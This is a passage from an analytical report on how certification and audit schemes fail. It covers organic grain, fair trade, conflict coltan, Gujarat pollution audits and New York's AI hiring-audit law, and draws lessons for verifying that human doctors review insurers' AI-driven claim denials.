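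The rule's most puzzling omission is that it doesn't require yield analysis, which it lists only as a "recommended best practice". USDA had already used yield analysis against fraud around the Black Sea, and says the rule's tracing and verification practices would have helped to stop Constant earlier. But an inspector can meet the mass-balance requirement without checking whether the farm has enough land to grow what it sells.

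### What has happened since

The new data has helped investigators catch some offenders. The first enforcement issue of the National Organic Program's *Organic Insider* bulletin describes two importers of Chinese goods, one selling plant extracts and juices and the other frozen vegetables. Investigators followed irregularities in the import data to both companies and found that they had sold products as organic without the required certificates. One importer couldn't show that its goods were organic at all, and its supplier lost its certification.

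Port officials now sample high-risk cargoes. According to another issue of the National Organic Program's *Organic Insider*, officials at Long Beach, California, refused entry to two shipments of pea protein. One carried the organic seal but had no certified importer or valid import certificate, and the other tested positive for a prohibited substance. Together they weighed more than 21 tons, roughly 1/800 of the weight of the 2016 soybean cargo.

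The program also received 755 complaints in 2025, compared with 732 in 2023. These figures are weak evidence of how common fraud is, since complaints may rise with more cheating or with closer scrutiny. Most complaints also allege something simpler than Constant's scheme. Of the cases open at the end of 2023, 69 percent concerned uncertified businesses that called their products organic, and 12 percent concerned fraud.

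In late 2024 the head of USDA's organic program, Jennifer Tucker, said that "up to 95%" of import certificates were valid. The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *USDA official* also describes the doubts of Lynn Clarkson, who runs a grain company and called the effort to stop fraud "whack-a-mole". Clarkson complained that USDA applies one rule to the whole world but can punish criminals only in the United States. The program had just warned certifiers about possible fraud in soybeans from West Africa, which by then supplied 42 percent of U.S. organic soybean meal imports.

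Even by Tucker's figure, at least one certificate in twenty was invalid. If "valid" means that an accredited certifier issued the certificate, conventional soybeans can have a valid one. USDA has also admitted that it struggles with the "sheer volume" of certificates and has difficulty tracing some goods that pass through a second country. To estimate how much fraud remains, USDA would have to pick shipments at random and trace each one back to the field. Sampling only suspicious shipments is better for catching fraud, but it can't show how common fraud is overall.

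Pratum Farms, an Oregon hazelnut farm, disputes the rule on different grounds. It sued USDA over foreign grower groups, in which certifiers inspect only a small share of the member farms (Pratum Farms, 2023). The farm argues that the 1990 organic law requires an annual inspection of every certified farm. USDA answers that these groups must run their own internal control systems. Most members therefore depend on colleagues to check them.

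### Quantities and incentives

Some of these lessons depend on physical limits. An acre can grow only so much corn, whatever a seller reports. Mass-balance checks, yield analysis and import certificates all use limits of this kind, and a reviewer-hours check applies the same arithmetic to the time of the insurer's doctors. These checks need accurate inputs, so the capacity figure should come from someone other than the person under suspicion, and the sales figure should include everything sold. They also measure only quantity, so they can't detect a farmer who sprays a certified field or a doctor who leaves a file open for six minutes without reading it.

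Most of the buyers were making money from the grain and had no reason to question it, which helps to explain why the fraud lasted so long. A lawyer for one of the Nebraska farmers argued in his client's defence that "nobody really lost any money", because every business in the chain resold the grain or the meat at organic prices. Nevada Soy complained after its own customer had cancelled an order, and the tip that worked came from a competitor who was losing business. The certifier was working for Constant, and The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history* (2019) adds that inspectors usually gave days or weeks of notice. The new rule requires some unannounced visits, but the farmer still pays the certifier.

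Constant's competitors could also see his prices and had a good idea of how much he was selling. An insurer's competitors can see its premiums, but not how many denials it sends or how many doctors it employs to review them. If a certifier required insurers to publish those two numbers, a rival or a journalist could calculate the average number of denials per doctor.

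## What fair-trade and conflict-mineral labels failed to detect

Organic inspectors can compare a farmer's sales with what the farmer's land could grow. Fair-trade and conflict-mineral schemes certify how people were treated, for instance that coffee growers received a decent price or that no militia taxed the miners. The coffee and the ore are the same whether or not those claims are true. These schemes are therefore an even closer parallel than organic certification to an insurer's claim that a doctor read each file.

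### When an honest label does little good

*Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn, 2022) describes two kinds of payment that fair trade offers coffee growers. Buyers must pay at least a minimum price for coffee sold as fair trade, even when the world price is lower. They also pay a premium on top of the price. Growers must spend the premium on projects that benefit producers and their communities, and decide democratically how to spend it.

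Suppose the minimum is $1.80 a pound, the premium is $0.20 and the world price is $1.50. A fair-trade sale then brings in $2.00 a pound, which is $0.50 more than an ordinary one. If the world price rises above the minimum, to $2.20, a fair-trade sale brings in only the $0.20 premium more than an ordinary one.

Growers receive these payments only if they find a fair-trade buyer, and *The Economics of Fair Trade* points out that certification doesn't guarantee one. Growers pay to certify their coffee and may still have to sell much of it at the ordinary price. De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, argue that this can eliminate the whole benefit, because the rules let any number of qualified growers join.

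*Fair Trade and Free Entry*, using data from an association of coffee cooperatives in Central America, finds that the expected benefit to producers was close to zero once the coffee they certified but could not sell as fair trade is counted. Suppose a fair-trade sale earns an extra 30 cents a pound and certification costs 6 cents a pound. A cooperative that certifies all its coffee and sells half of it as fair trade gains an average of 15 cents a pound, or 9 cents after paying for certification. Other cooperatives then get certified too, but shoppers don't buy any more fair-trade coffee than before. Cooperatives keep joining until each can sell only a fifth of its crop as fair trade, at which point the average gain is 6 cents a pound and only covers the cost of certification.

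The growers meet the standard and the buyers pay the minimum price, so an auditor who checked every invoice would find nothing wrong. This problem may not occur everywhere, though. *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification*, Dragusanu and Nunn's earlier version of the Costa Rican research, covers all of the country's coffee mills from 1999 to 2014 and reports that certification was associated with higher prices, sales and revenues, especially when world prices were low. Families also had higher incomes, though the gains within the coffee sector were uneven. Revenue leaves out the cost of certification, which may explain part of the difference between the studies, but the higher incomes suggest that some of the money reached people.

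An insurer whose certificate is true could be just as disappointed. Having doctors read the files costs it $750,000 a year more than having them rubber-stamp decisions, and it earns that back only from customers who choose it for the label. If twenty honest rivals get the same label, those customers will be divided among them, and the insurer may not recover the cost. A certifier should therefore treat whether the doctors read the files and whether anyone benefits as separate questions.

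Fair-trade prices are also easier to audit than working conditions, because the buyer and the seller each have a copy of the invoice. If an inspector announces her visit, a farm can send children home for the day, and a picker who fears losing her job may repeat the wage her manager told her to give. The insurer's doctors would be in much the same position if an auditor asked them in the company's offices whether they read every file, since any who didn't could risk their jobs by admitting it.

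### How a bag of ore gets its tag

Coltan is the ore of tantalum, a metal used in the tiny capacitors that phones, laptops and cars need. Much of it comes from the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where miners dig it out by hand and armed groups have lived off the mines for decades. In 2009 the tin industry's trade association set up a scheme called ITSCI (the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative) to keep ore that had financed those groups off the world market. The tantalum industry later joined. Global Witness' *The ITSCI Laundromat* (2022), an investigation by a British campaign group, explains the steps in Congo:

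1. Officials visit a mine and rate it green if they find no armed groups there and no children under 15 or pregnant women working.
2. At a green mine, a government agent seals each bag of ore with a numbered tag and enters the number, the weight and the name of the mine in a logbook.
3. A trader may open the bag to process the ore, after which an official from a different agency reseals it with a second tag.
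4. The bag goes to an exporter, who needs a regional certificate to ship it, and then to a smelter abroad.

Pact, an American charity, distributes the tags for ITSCI and reports problems. ITSCI also estimates how much each mine can produce so it can detect when a mine uses too many tags, which is another mass-balance check.

A tag can prove that an official sealed a bag, but nobody can tell by looking at the ore whether he sealed it at the right mine. Ore from a forbidden mine enters the certified supply chain when somebody puts a genuine tag on it, which was not difficult. IPIS, a Belgian research institute, surveyed ITSCI mines in 2020 and found that the agents responsible for sealing bags visited almost 40 percent of the mines less than once a month, so ore waited in sheds or traders' homes. A year earlier, IPIS had found that bags from 42 percent of the mines it visited were sealed elsewhere.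 Traders commonly attached the tags themselves, which ITSCI's rules forbid.

The officials had reasons to help. In one mining town, agents at the mines received $50 to $100 a month and the officials who applied the second tag about $30, so selling tags was tempting. Many also considered it patriotic to tag everything, because they believed any ore they turned away would cross the border and be counted as Rwandan. According to Global Witness, two local offices competed for the right to tag.

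### The abandoned mine at Chembeke

Nzibira, a trading town in the province of South Kivu, handled about a tenth of the ore that ITSCI tagged in the province in 2020. In the first three months of 2021, officials there tagged 82,859 kilograms. Global Witness asked people in government and industry how much the seven green mines nearby were producing, and their estimates came to 16,128 kilograms, less than 20 percent of the tagged amount. In another sector, Luhago, the investigators estimated that more than 90 percent of the ore was illegitimate.

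Global Witness acknowledges that ore from an unapproved mine doesn't necessarily fund a war. But four sources said that some of the ore at Nzibira came from Lukoma, a mine that a militia occupied until May 2021. Miners there had to work for the militia one to three hours a week, and traders paid it about $5 for each 50-kilogram parcel of tin ore. The militia gave receipts, and one interviewee said that officials often saw them and tagged the bags anyway.

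ITSCI (2022) rejected nearly all of this. It replied that about 25 of its mines supply Nzibira, so it was wrong to compare the town's total with the output of only seven. It also said that people involved in the local trade considered other routes for fraud more likely than the one from Lukoma. This second argument is weak because the local bodies that had rejected the allegation at a meeting in August 2021 included the agency whose staff attach the mine tags.

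The first argument could explain the missing 67 tonnes, though 18 other mines would each have had to produce about 3.7 tonnes in the quarter, compared with an average of 2.3 for the seven that Global Witness counted. But it doesn't explain Chembeke, which the records credit with 22,825 kilograms in the quarter. Global Witness estimated the mine's real output at 348 kilograms and photographed it abandoned. Unless that estimate is wildly wrong, most of the tags from Chembeke gave a false origin, even if the ore came from somewhere harmless. Global Witness later added that only the mines in its report appear in the official records, and ITSCI had not named the others.

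Publishing production figures for each mine would do much to settle the argument, because anyone could then visit a mine and judge whether its figure was believable. ITSCI told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2011 that it would publish such figures for Congo, but it has since cited commercial confidentiality as a reason not to.

It has a better reason for withholding its estimates of what each mine could produce, which is that reported production tends to rise to the maximum when it shares them. The same would happen with doctors' reviews. If an auditor announced that she wouldn't believe more than ten reviews an hour, insurers would report no more than ten. A certifier would do better to publish what people claim to have done, but not the figure at which it becomes suspicious.

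ITSCI's funding is also disputed. Companies at the mining end of the trade supplied 97 percent of it in 2019, mostly through levies on tagged ore. ITSCI answers that it runs at cost, so nobody profits from a higher volume. But it still has salaries to pay, and Pact itself has written that each member pays less when the system covers more ore.

### Rubaya

The mines around Rubaya, in North Kivu, produce about 15 percent of the world's tantalum. Armed groups raided them repeatedly in 2023, and the ITSCI traceability scheme stopped tagging ore there that December. By the end of April 2024, M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda's army, had captured the mines. Without tags, the ore could not legally leave Congo, so in one sense the scheme had worked.

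The UN Group of Experts, which investigates the conflict for the Security Council, estimated that smugglers moved more than 120 tonnes of the ore to Rwanda each month between May and October 2024. It called this the region's largest contamination of mineral supply chains in a decade, and estimated that M23 earned $800,000 a month by taxing the trade. Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026) cites these figures and reports that four traders said their smuggled coltan received ITSCI tags in Rwanda. One said that once an exporter's staff have attached the tags, "it becomes Rwandan coltan". Another said that he could phone the mining authorities and they would bring him as many tags as he needed.

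ITSCI (2026) denies that Rwandan officials have unlimited tags. It says it hands them out every two weeks, according to what each mine can plausibly produce. It also complains that Global Witness has not traced any shipment to the financing of the conflict. It had earlier questioned the UN figure of 120 tonnes of coltan smuggled in each month. At that rate, smugglers would have brought in 960 tonnes between May and December 2024, but the amount ITSCI tagged in Rwanda that year rose by only about 300 tonnes.

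Both numbers could be right. Some of the ore may have replaced coltan that people were already smuggling before M23 arrived, as Global Witness suggests, and some may have left Rwanda without ITSCI's tags. ITSCI's own statistics are consistent with the second explanation. In 2025 other countries recorded 3,264 tonnes of tantalum imports from Rwanda, and ITSCI had traced only 2,038 of them.

Coltan, unlike a denial letter, carries a trace of its origin. German researchers developed a test that identifies where ore comes from by its chemical composition, but Rwanda has questioned its reliability and refused to use it. Global Witness also saw an ordinary laboratory result that was suspicious because it graded a sample from Rwanda at over 41 percent tantalum, far richer than the country's ore usually is. An origin test could show that coltan came from Congo, but not whether a child dug it up or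 a militia taxed it.

ITSCI did suspend four of the exporters that Global Witness named, and it opened serious cases against three more. The aftermath resembles the market for credit ratings, where issuers can take their business to a rival agency. Philbert Trading Minerals lost its ITSCI membership rights in November 2025 and started working with a rival scheme, Better Mining, the same month. Sunrise Metal Company stopped exporting after its suspension in April 2025, and a company with the same address in its corporate documents began selling to three of Sunrise's customers. That company also joined Better Mining in April. Better Mining denies that it has tagged ore from the conflict and says it has not decided whether to accept Sunrise itself.

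M23 still held the mines in September 2026, according to a Global Witness statement (allAfrica, *Conflict Coltan, AI Demand and the Risk of Runaway Harm*, 2026). That month, Amnesty International accused the group of abusing miners and trafficking gold and coltan to Rwanda, and said the plunder may amount to a war crime (allAfrica, *M23 Fighters Abused Miners and Trafficked Gold and Coltan to Rwanda*, 2026).

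### Eight smelters, eight passes

ITSCI counts about 2,500 mining sites, far more than anyone could watch continuously, but most of Rwanda's coltan goes to just eight smelters: six in China, one in Kazakhstan and one in Thailand. After smelting, nobody can tell one mine's tantalum from another's. Smelters are therefore the last good place to check where it came from, which is why the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body, arranges audits of them.

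The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) has not recognised ITSCI as support for a smelter's audit since November 2022, Argus Media reported. In 2024 it rejected ITSCI's application to return. *RMI Update on ITSCI Recognition and Great Lakes Region Due Diligence* gives as one reason that a 2022 assessment of ITSCI included no visits to high-risk mines in Congo. An earlier assessment for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had found ITSCI's written standard fully in line with OECD guidance. The Amsterdam District Court made a similar judgement when it accepted Uber's description of its review procedure.

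RMI's auditors then assessed all eight smelters in 2024 and 2025, and all passed. Global Witness says at least four had probably processed coltan from Rubaya. The audit reports on two smelters indicated that they bought nothing from high-risk areas, though trade data showed them buying from Rwanda at the time.

In its *RMI Statement Regarding Global Witness Report on Coltan* (2026), the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) replied that the shipping data can't establish where or when the ore was mined, and that one shipment had sat in a warehouse for more than a year. It also said that its auditors examine hundreds or thousands of transactions. That is a reasonable defence against accusations about particular shipments, but it doesn't answer Global Witness's more interesting criticism that each auditor sees only one smelter's purchases. Suppose a mine can produce 10 tonnes a month but sells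 9 tonnes a month to each of four smelters. Each auditor finds a believable 9 tonnes, and none of them sees that the total is 36. RMI says it has begun discussing how it might use broader trade data.

A check on the hours of the insurer's doctors has the same weakness. A doctor could claim 1,900 hours of reviews a year at each of five insurers, and each insurer's auditor would see a normal full-time job. The five claims add up to 9,500 hours, but a year has only 8,760. To catch her, the auditors would have to combine their records and match them by name or licence number.

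RMI's rules state that passing an audit does not mean a smelter's material is free of links to conflict, but buyers often assume it does. The EU recognised the audits in 2025, so importers can rely on them to meet their obligations, although the European Commission reminded them that they remain responsible themselves.

The audits have since become harder to carry out. On 5 August 2026 China banned people and organisations in the country from dealing with the Responsible Business Alliance, to which RMI belongs. The ban was retaliation for American sanctions over alleged forced labour, as Xinhua's *China announces countermeasures against six U.S. entities* (2026) explains. Fehling's *Official Statement*, written for the tantalum trade's international association, reports that RMI postponed its assessments in China. RMI also extended the most recent audits of Chinese smelters "until further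 notice", which keeps the smelters on its public list, according to the Responsible Minerals Initiative's *RBA Statement on China Ministry of Commerce Decision* (2026). Buyers who consult the list may therefore be relying on an old audit that has no expiry date and has not been followed by a new one.

### What companies told the regulator

American law instead makes the buyers report. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 led the SEC to require companies that use tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold to look into where the metals came from and file a report each year. Kavanagh points out in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that a company that discovers it has financed a militia only has to disclose this and faces no penalty for the financing.

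The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviews companies' conflict-mineral filings. It estimated that 62 percent of the companies that went beyond a first inquiry in 2023 reported that they could not determine where their minerals came from, up from 53 percent the year before. The number of companies filing fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022.

These filings are probably honest, but a company can write "we could not determine the origin" every year, comply with the law and keep buying from the same suppliers. If the law let insurers report that they could not determine whether a doctor had read the file, many would no doubt report that instead of finding out.

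GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) concludes that peace and security in Congo have not improved under the SEC's disclosure rule. According to Cooley PubCo (2024), the SEC disputed some of the findings and methods, and GAO made changes that it said did not materially affect the results. Peace is also a lot to expect from disclosure in a region where more than 100 armed groups fight over land and identity as well as minerals. But experts and people in the industry told GAO that the rule had encouraged companies to trace their supplies and had raised awareness of the problem.

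The government has shown little interest in whether the audits behind such reports are reliable. The Commerce Department told GAO that it planned no further work to assess their accuracy until the SEC decided whether to revise the rule. Companies still had to file for 2025 by 1 June 2026, though Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) notes that enforcement relief still applies to some of the due-diligence provisions.

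### Who found the problems

The most damaging evidence came from people the schemes did not employ. Global Witness's researchers went to Chembeke and found nobody mining. For the 2026 report, they posed as a trader from Rubaya with coltan to sell and contacted Sunrise Metal Company, which offered to buy it and help with the border crossing. An ordinary audit of the company's paperwork is unlikely to reveal such an offer.

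Outside investigations also have weaknesses. The smugglers who talk to investigators are anonymous and may hold grudges, and ITSCI says the sources for the 2022 report included "experts" associated with a failed arbitration case. Investigators also focus on the worst sites, so the 80 percent figure from Nzibira does not show the share of bad ore in the whole system.

Insiders also knew a good deal. A former Pact manager, who ran the ITSCI project in Rwanda from 2011 to 2014, said his team often found that mines received tags even though nobody was working there. He estimated that only about 10 percent of the minerals Rwanda exported had been mined there. He told Global Witness that he had reported serious wrongdoing by large companies to ITSCI's secretariat, which did not make it public. ITSCI calls him unreliable, and Pact says he exaggerates. ITSCI now has a confidential address for whistleblowers,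 and RMI has a complaints mechanism. But each sends complaints to the organisation they may embarrass, so an insurer's doctors would also need a way to contact the regulator.

ITSCI deserves credit for publishing its problems. It reported 1,325 incidents in 2021, including 876 concerning tags, implausible quantities and other gaps in traceability, and Global Witness used its incident reports to identify suspicious exporters. Better Mining publishes neither its members' names nor the risks it finds. ITSCI complains, with some justification, that its openness has drawn more criticism than its rivals receive. A certifier of human review would likewise look like the worst one if it alone had to publish its failed audits. In April 2026 a group of charities pressed RMI to strengthen the transparency requirements in its programmes (Human Rights Watch, *Letter to Responsible Minerals Initiative Re.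 Advancing Transparency*, 2026).

None of the ways around these labels depends on coffee or coltan, and an insurer could use every one of them.

| Failure | How it can happen on a farm or at a mine | How it can happen with human review |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine tag on the wrong goods | An official credits ore from a militia's mine to an approved one | A clerk approves denials under the login of a real doctor |
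| An announced audit | The farm sends children home for the day | Doctors read every page during the week of the audit |
| A coached worker | A picker repeats the wage her manager told her to give | A doctor recites the review manual to the auditor |
| A local official with a stake | A badly paid agent earns money or goodwill by tagging everything | The supervisor who vouches for the reviews gets a bonus for clearing the backlog |
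| An audit of one buyer at a time | A mine sells four smelters more than it could dig | A doctor claims full-time hours at five insurers |
| A limit that everyone knows | Reported production rises to the certifier's estimate | Every file stays open for exactly six minutes |
| A more obliging certifier | A suspended exporter joins a rival scheme | An insurer that fails its audit hires another auditor |

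## Choosing, paying and checking the auditor

Models of certifiers predict that auditors will go easy on clients who can replace them. A field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, measured how bad real reports become under that arrangement and how much a different one improves them.

### Readings just under the limit

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's high-polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its air and water, and sends the results to the state regulator. The scheme was strict on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new licence every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose the licence for a false report.

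*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audit results unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but the work cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

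The researchers and the regulator randomly chose 240 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to stay under the old system. For two years they assigned each of the other 233 an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not when one would happen. In 2010, the second year, their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

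Late in the experiment, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at some of the plants under the old system. There, 29 percent of auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. The pattern was clearest for particles from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported 73 percent of plants as just under the limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it) and only 7 percent as over it. The back-checks found 19 percent just under the limit and 59 percent over it.

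Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, with about 5 false passes in 100 readings instead of 29. Some cheating or carelessness remained. Auditors still reported 39 percent of the particle readings as just under the limit, while back-checks found 14 percent in that range.

The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator took severe action mainly against extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants had the most to lose from a bad report. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or ordered its power cut off less than 10 percent of the time. For plants at more than ten times the limit,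 it did so over 70 percent of the time.

Increasing government inspections had less effect than reforming the audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a parallel trial in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a report to their funder. The trial roughly doubled inspections, from two a year to four. Plants received more citations for violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution.

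### The same auditors under two sets of rules

Nine of the 42 audit firms in the first year, and 15 of the 34 in the second, worked under both the old and new systems at once, so the researchers could compare each firm's reports under the two. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading at plants under the new rules, which suggests that the new system didn't simply attract better auditors. Higher pay alone can't easily explain the difference either, since a firm could have spent the extra money on better work for all its clients.

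The strictest comparison by Duflo and colleagues, which looked only at the gap between these firms' readings and the back-checks, gave weaker evidence. The new rules still seemed to help, but the sample was small and the result was not statistically significant. Even so, the evidence suggests that honesty depended less on which firm did the audit than on the terms it worked under. A regulator that approved auditors on qualifications alone would have approved these firms for both groups.

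The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most, because every plant under the new system received all of it and there were too few plants to test each part separately. The accuracy bonus may have had an effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new rules, with no similar rise elsewhere. But the researchers did not introduce the bonus at random, so another change that year may have caused the rise.

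The parts also depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody checks them, they can keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the plant. If somebody checks them but the plant still chooses, auditors known for leniency still get work. If a regulator assigns auditors at random for a fee below the cost of measuring, the auditors have to lose money or make up the readings. So an insurer that offers to pay into a common pool only if it can pick its own auditor can't cite Gujarat as support for that arrangement.

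In January 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their audits, according to 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the study. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who double-check the audits might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Who finds fewer violations

Audits of factories that supply clothing, toys and electronics offer a far larger sample, though without back-checks. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company had carried them out between 2004 and 2009 to see whether factories followed their customers' rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The study compared audits of the same factory, allowing for differences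 such as the size of the audit team.

| Circumstance | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all female, instead of all male | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all male | 7% more |
| The best-trained member had taken one more auditing course | 0.14 more per audit |
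| The visit was unannounced | No clear difference |

Auditors with more years at the company also recorded more violations, though each extra year added fewer than the one before. A graduate degree made no clear difference. Training in particular skills, such as spotting a doctored payroll, seems to have been more useful.

Nobody rechecked the factories to see which reports were right, so a report with more violations may sometimes reflect a fussier auditor. But it is hard to think of an innocent reason why the same factory should look 8 percent better when it pays. That effect seems small compared with the change in Gujarat, although the studies measured different things. Buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid probably had less power over its auditor than a plant in Gujarat did. Changing who pays may achieve little on its own.

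All these differences arose within a single company. Managers of auditing firms told Short and colleagues that they mostly assigned auditors by availability, language and minimum training. A certifier that approves an auditing firm should therefore also ask which auditors it will send.

Auditors can miss even obvious dangers. In 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Short and colleagues recount that only weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions that forbids such hazards. It is much easier to check whether a door is locked than whether a doctor is paying attention. A surprise back-check in those weeks might have found the exits locked, and it would have cost very little compared with the harm the fire caused.

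### New York's hiring audits

New York City has had a market in AI audits since July 2023. Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose whom to promote. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias by race and sex every year, and the employer must publish a summary. As in Gujarat's old system, the employer or the tool's supplier finds and pays the auditor.

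An employer can avoid the audit altogether by claiming human involvement. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human judgement. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that employers who make sure human managers play the predominant role can properly say that the law doesn't cover them. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. As a result, when an employer publishes no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it broke the law or was exempt. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation in their 2024 paper *Null Compliance*.

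Few employers have published an audit. The city kept no public register, so Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) spent hundreds of hours searching. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, which often includes automated screening.

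The main measure in the audits is an "impact ratio". If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. American regulators treat anything lower as a warning sign, although the New York law sets no minimum. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. If these applicants all belonged to whichever group made the result worst, 70 percent of the ratios could have fallen below 0.8. If they resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28 percent.

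Auditors may also combine data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes little or no data from its own hiring. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and some used scores from a random-number generator. Random scores will usually look fair, however the tool treats real applicants.

An independent auditor would not fix all of these problems. Much of what Gerchick and colleagues criticise was within the rules, and even an honest audit shows little if its test is weak. Randomly assigning auditors can make them more willing to report that an insurer broke its promise, but only if the promise is specific enough for an auditor to tell whether it was broken.

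The city also checked the audits badly. In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

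Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these bias audits, so it has an interest in the subject, but their account is unflattering to the industry. They list auditor independence among the 17 potential problems. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. This matters because rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since become more aggressive in general and has gained money and staff. Bias audits may or may not benefit from these changes.

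### A pool for the insurer

The insurance regulator is the obvious body to run a Gujarat-style system for health insurers. It could collect a levy from every insurer that claims human review, assign approved auditors at random and pay them a fixed fee. Where a government programme makes the denials, the agency that saves money from them shouldn't choose the auditor. A legislature's audit office could choose one instead. Book publishing has no such regulator. A publishers' association could run a pool, but the audits would cover its own members, so libraries or prize organisers would be better placed to commission the back-checks.

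In Gujarat, the back-checkers came from colleges that were not licensed to audit those plants, so they did not compete with the auditors for work. Medical schools could back-check the audits of insurers. They would repeat a fifth of the audits and draw the records directly from the insurer, because a back-checker who starts from the auditor's notes may only copy the auditor's mistakes.

Suppose an auditor handles ten insurers and signs all ten certificates without checking anything. If each certificate has a 20 percent chance of a back-check, the chance of facing at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. An auditor who does a favour for only one insurer faces a 20 percent chance. Random assignment works better in that case, because the favour brings the auditor no future business. The insurer could still offer a bribe, but it would have to approach an auditor it doesn't know.

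To check a pollution audit, a college could put its own instrument in the chimney, but nobody can watch a doctor's review after it has happened. The back-checker can only repeat the auditor's tests on the evidence left behind. If the insurer has falsified its logs, the auditor and the back-checker will reach the same wrong conclusion. Their agreement therefore shows only that the auditor reported the evidence truthfully.

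The same problem limits bonuses for accuracy. The pool could safely reward an auditor for agreeing with a back-checker on facts, such as whether a doctor was on leave or whether anyone opened page 40 of a file, because both should reach the same answer. Whether a treatment was medically necessary is a judgement, so a bonus for agreeing on it would encourage auditors to guess what the back-checker will think.

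None of this works unless the auditor has access to the evidence. Auditors in New York had trouble getting the data they needed, according to interviews that Gerchick and colleagues cite. The insurer's auditor would need the complete list of denials so that she, rather than the insurer, picks the sample. She would also need the original logs, the doctors' working hours, a way to run test cases through the AI system, and private conversations with doctors, including some who have left. The insurer should have to agree to all this before it may advertise the claim, since it has little reason to agree afterwards.

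### Cost, confidentiality and too few auditors

Suppose an audit costs $50,000 and a back-check $20,000. If one audit in five is back-checked, the average cost is $54,000 per insurer, or 54 cents for each of the 100,000 denials. That is about 7 percent of the $800,000 that genuine review costs. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 a plant in total, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and that lower pollution brought benefits of $7,300 a plant, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

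Cost is a better objection for small sellers. A self-published novelist can't pay thousands of dollars to prove that she wrote her book. If a pool of authors shares the cost of checking a random one in 20 of their books, at $500 a check, each author would owe $25 per book. Most certified books would then go unchecked, and the label should state this.

Insurers will also object that patients' files are private and that their own AI systems are trade secrets. Both are good reasons to restrict who sees the evidence, but not to keep it from everyone. The auditor can read files on the insurer's own computers, under a duty of secrecy, and take away only her findings. Copies for the back-checker can omit patients' names but must keep doctors' names, because a certifier needs them to add up each doctor's hours. An insurer should be able to reject an auditor who also works for a rival, but only for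 a stated reason and only once or twice. Otherwise it could keep rejecting auditors until it got the one it wanted.

Low pay may partly explain a shortage of auditors. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered at the higher fee in both years than the experiment could use. The workload is also manageable. At six minutes each, reading 300 sampled files per insurer takes 30 hours. Reading the files for a hundred insurers would take 3,000 hours, less than two full-time doctors could do in a year.

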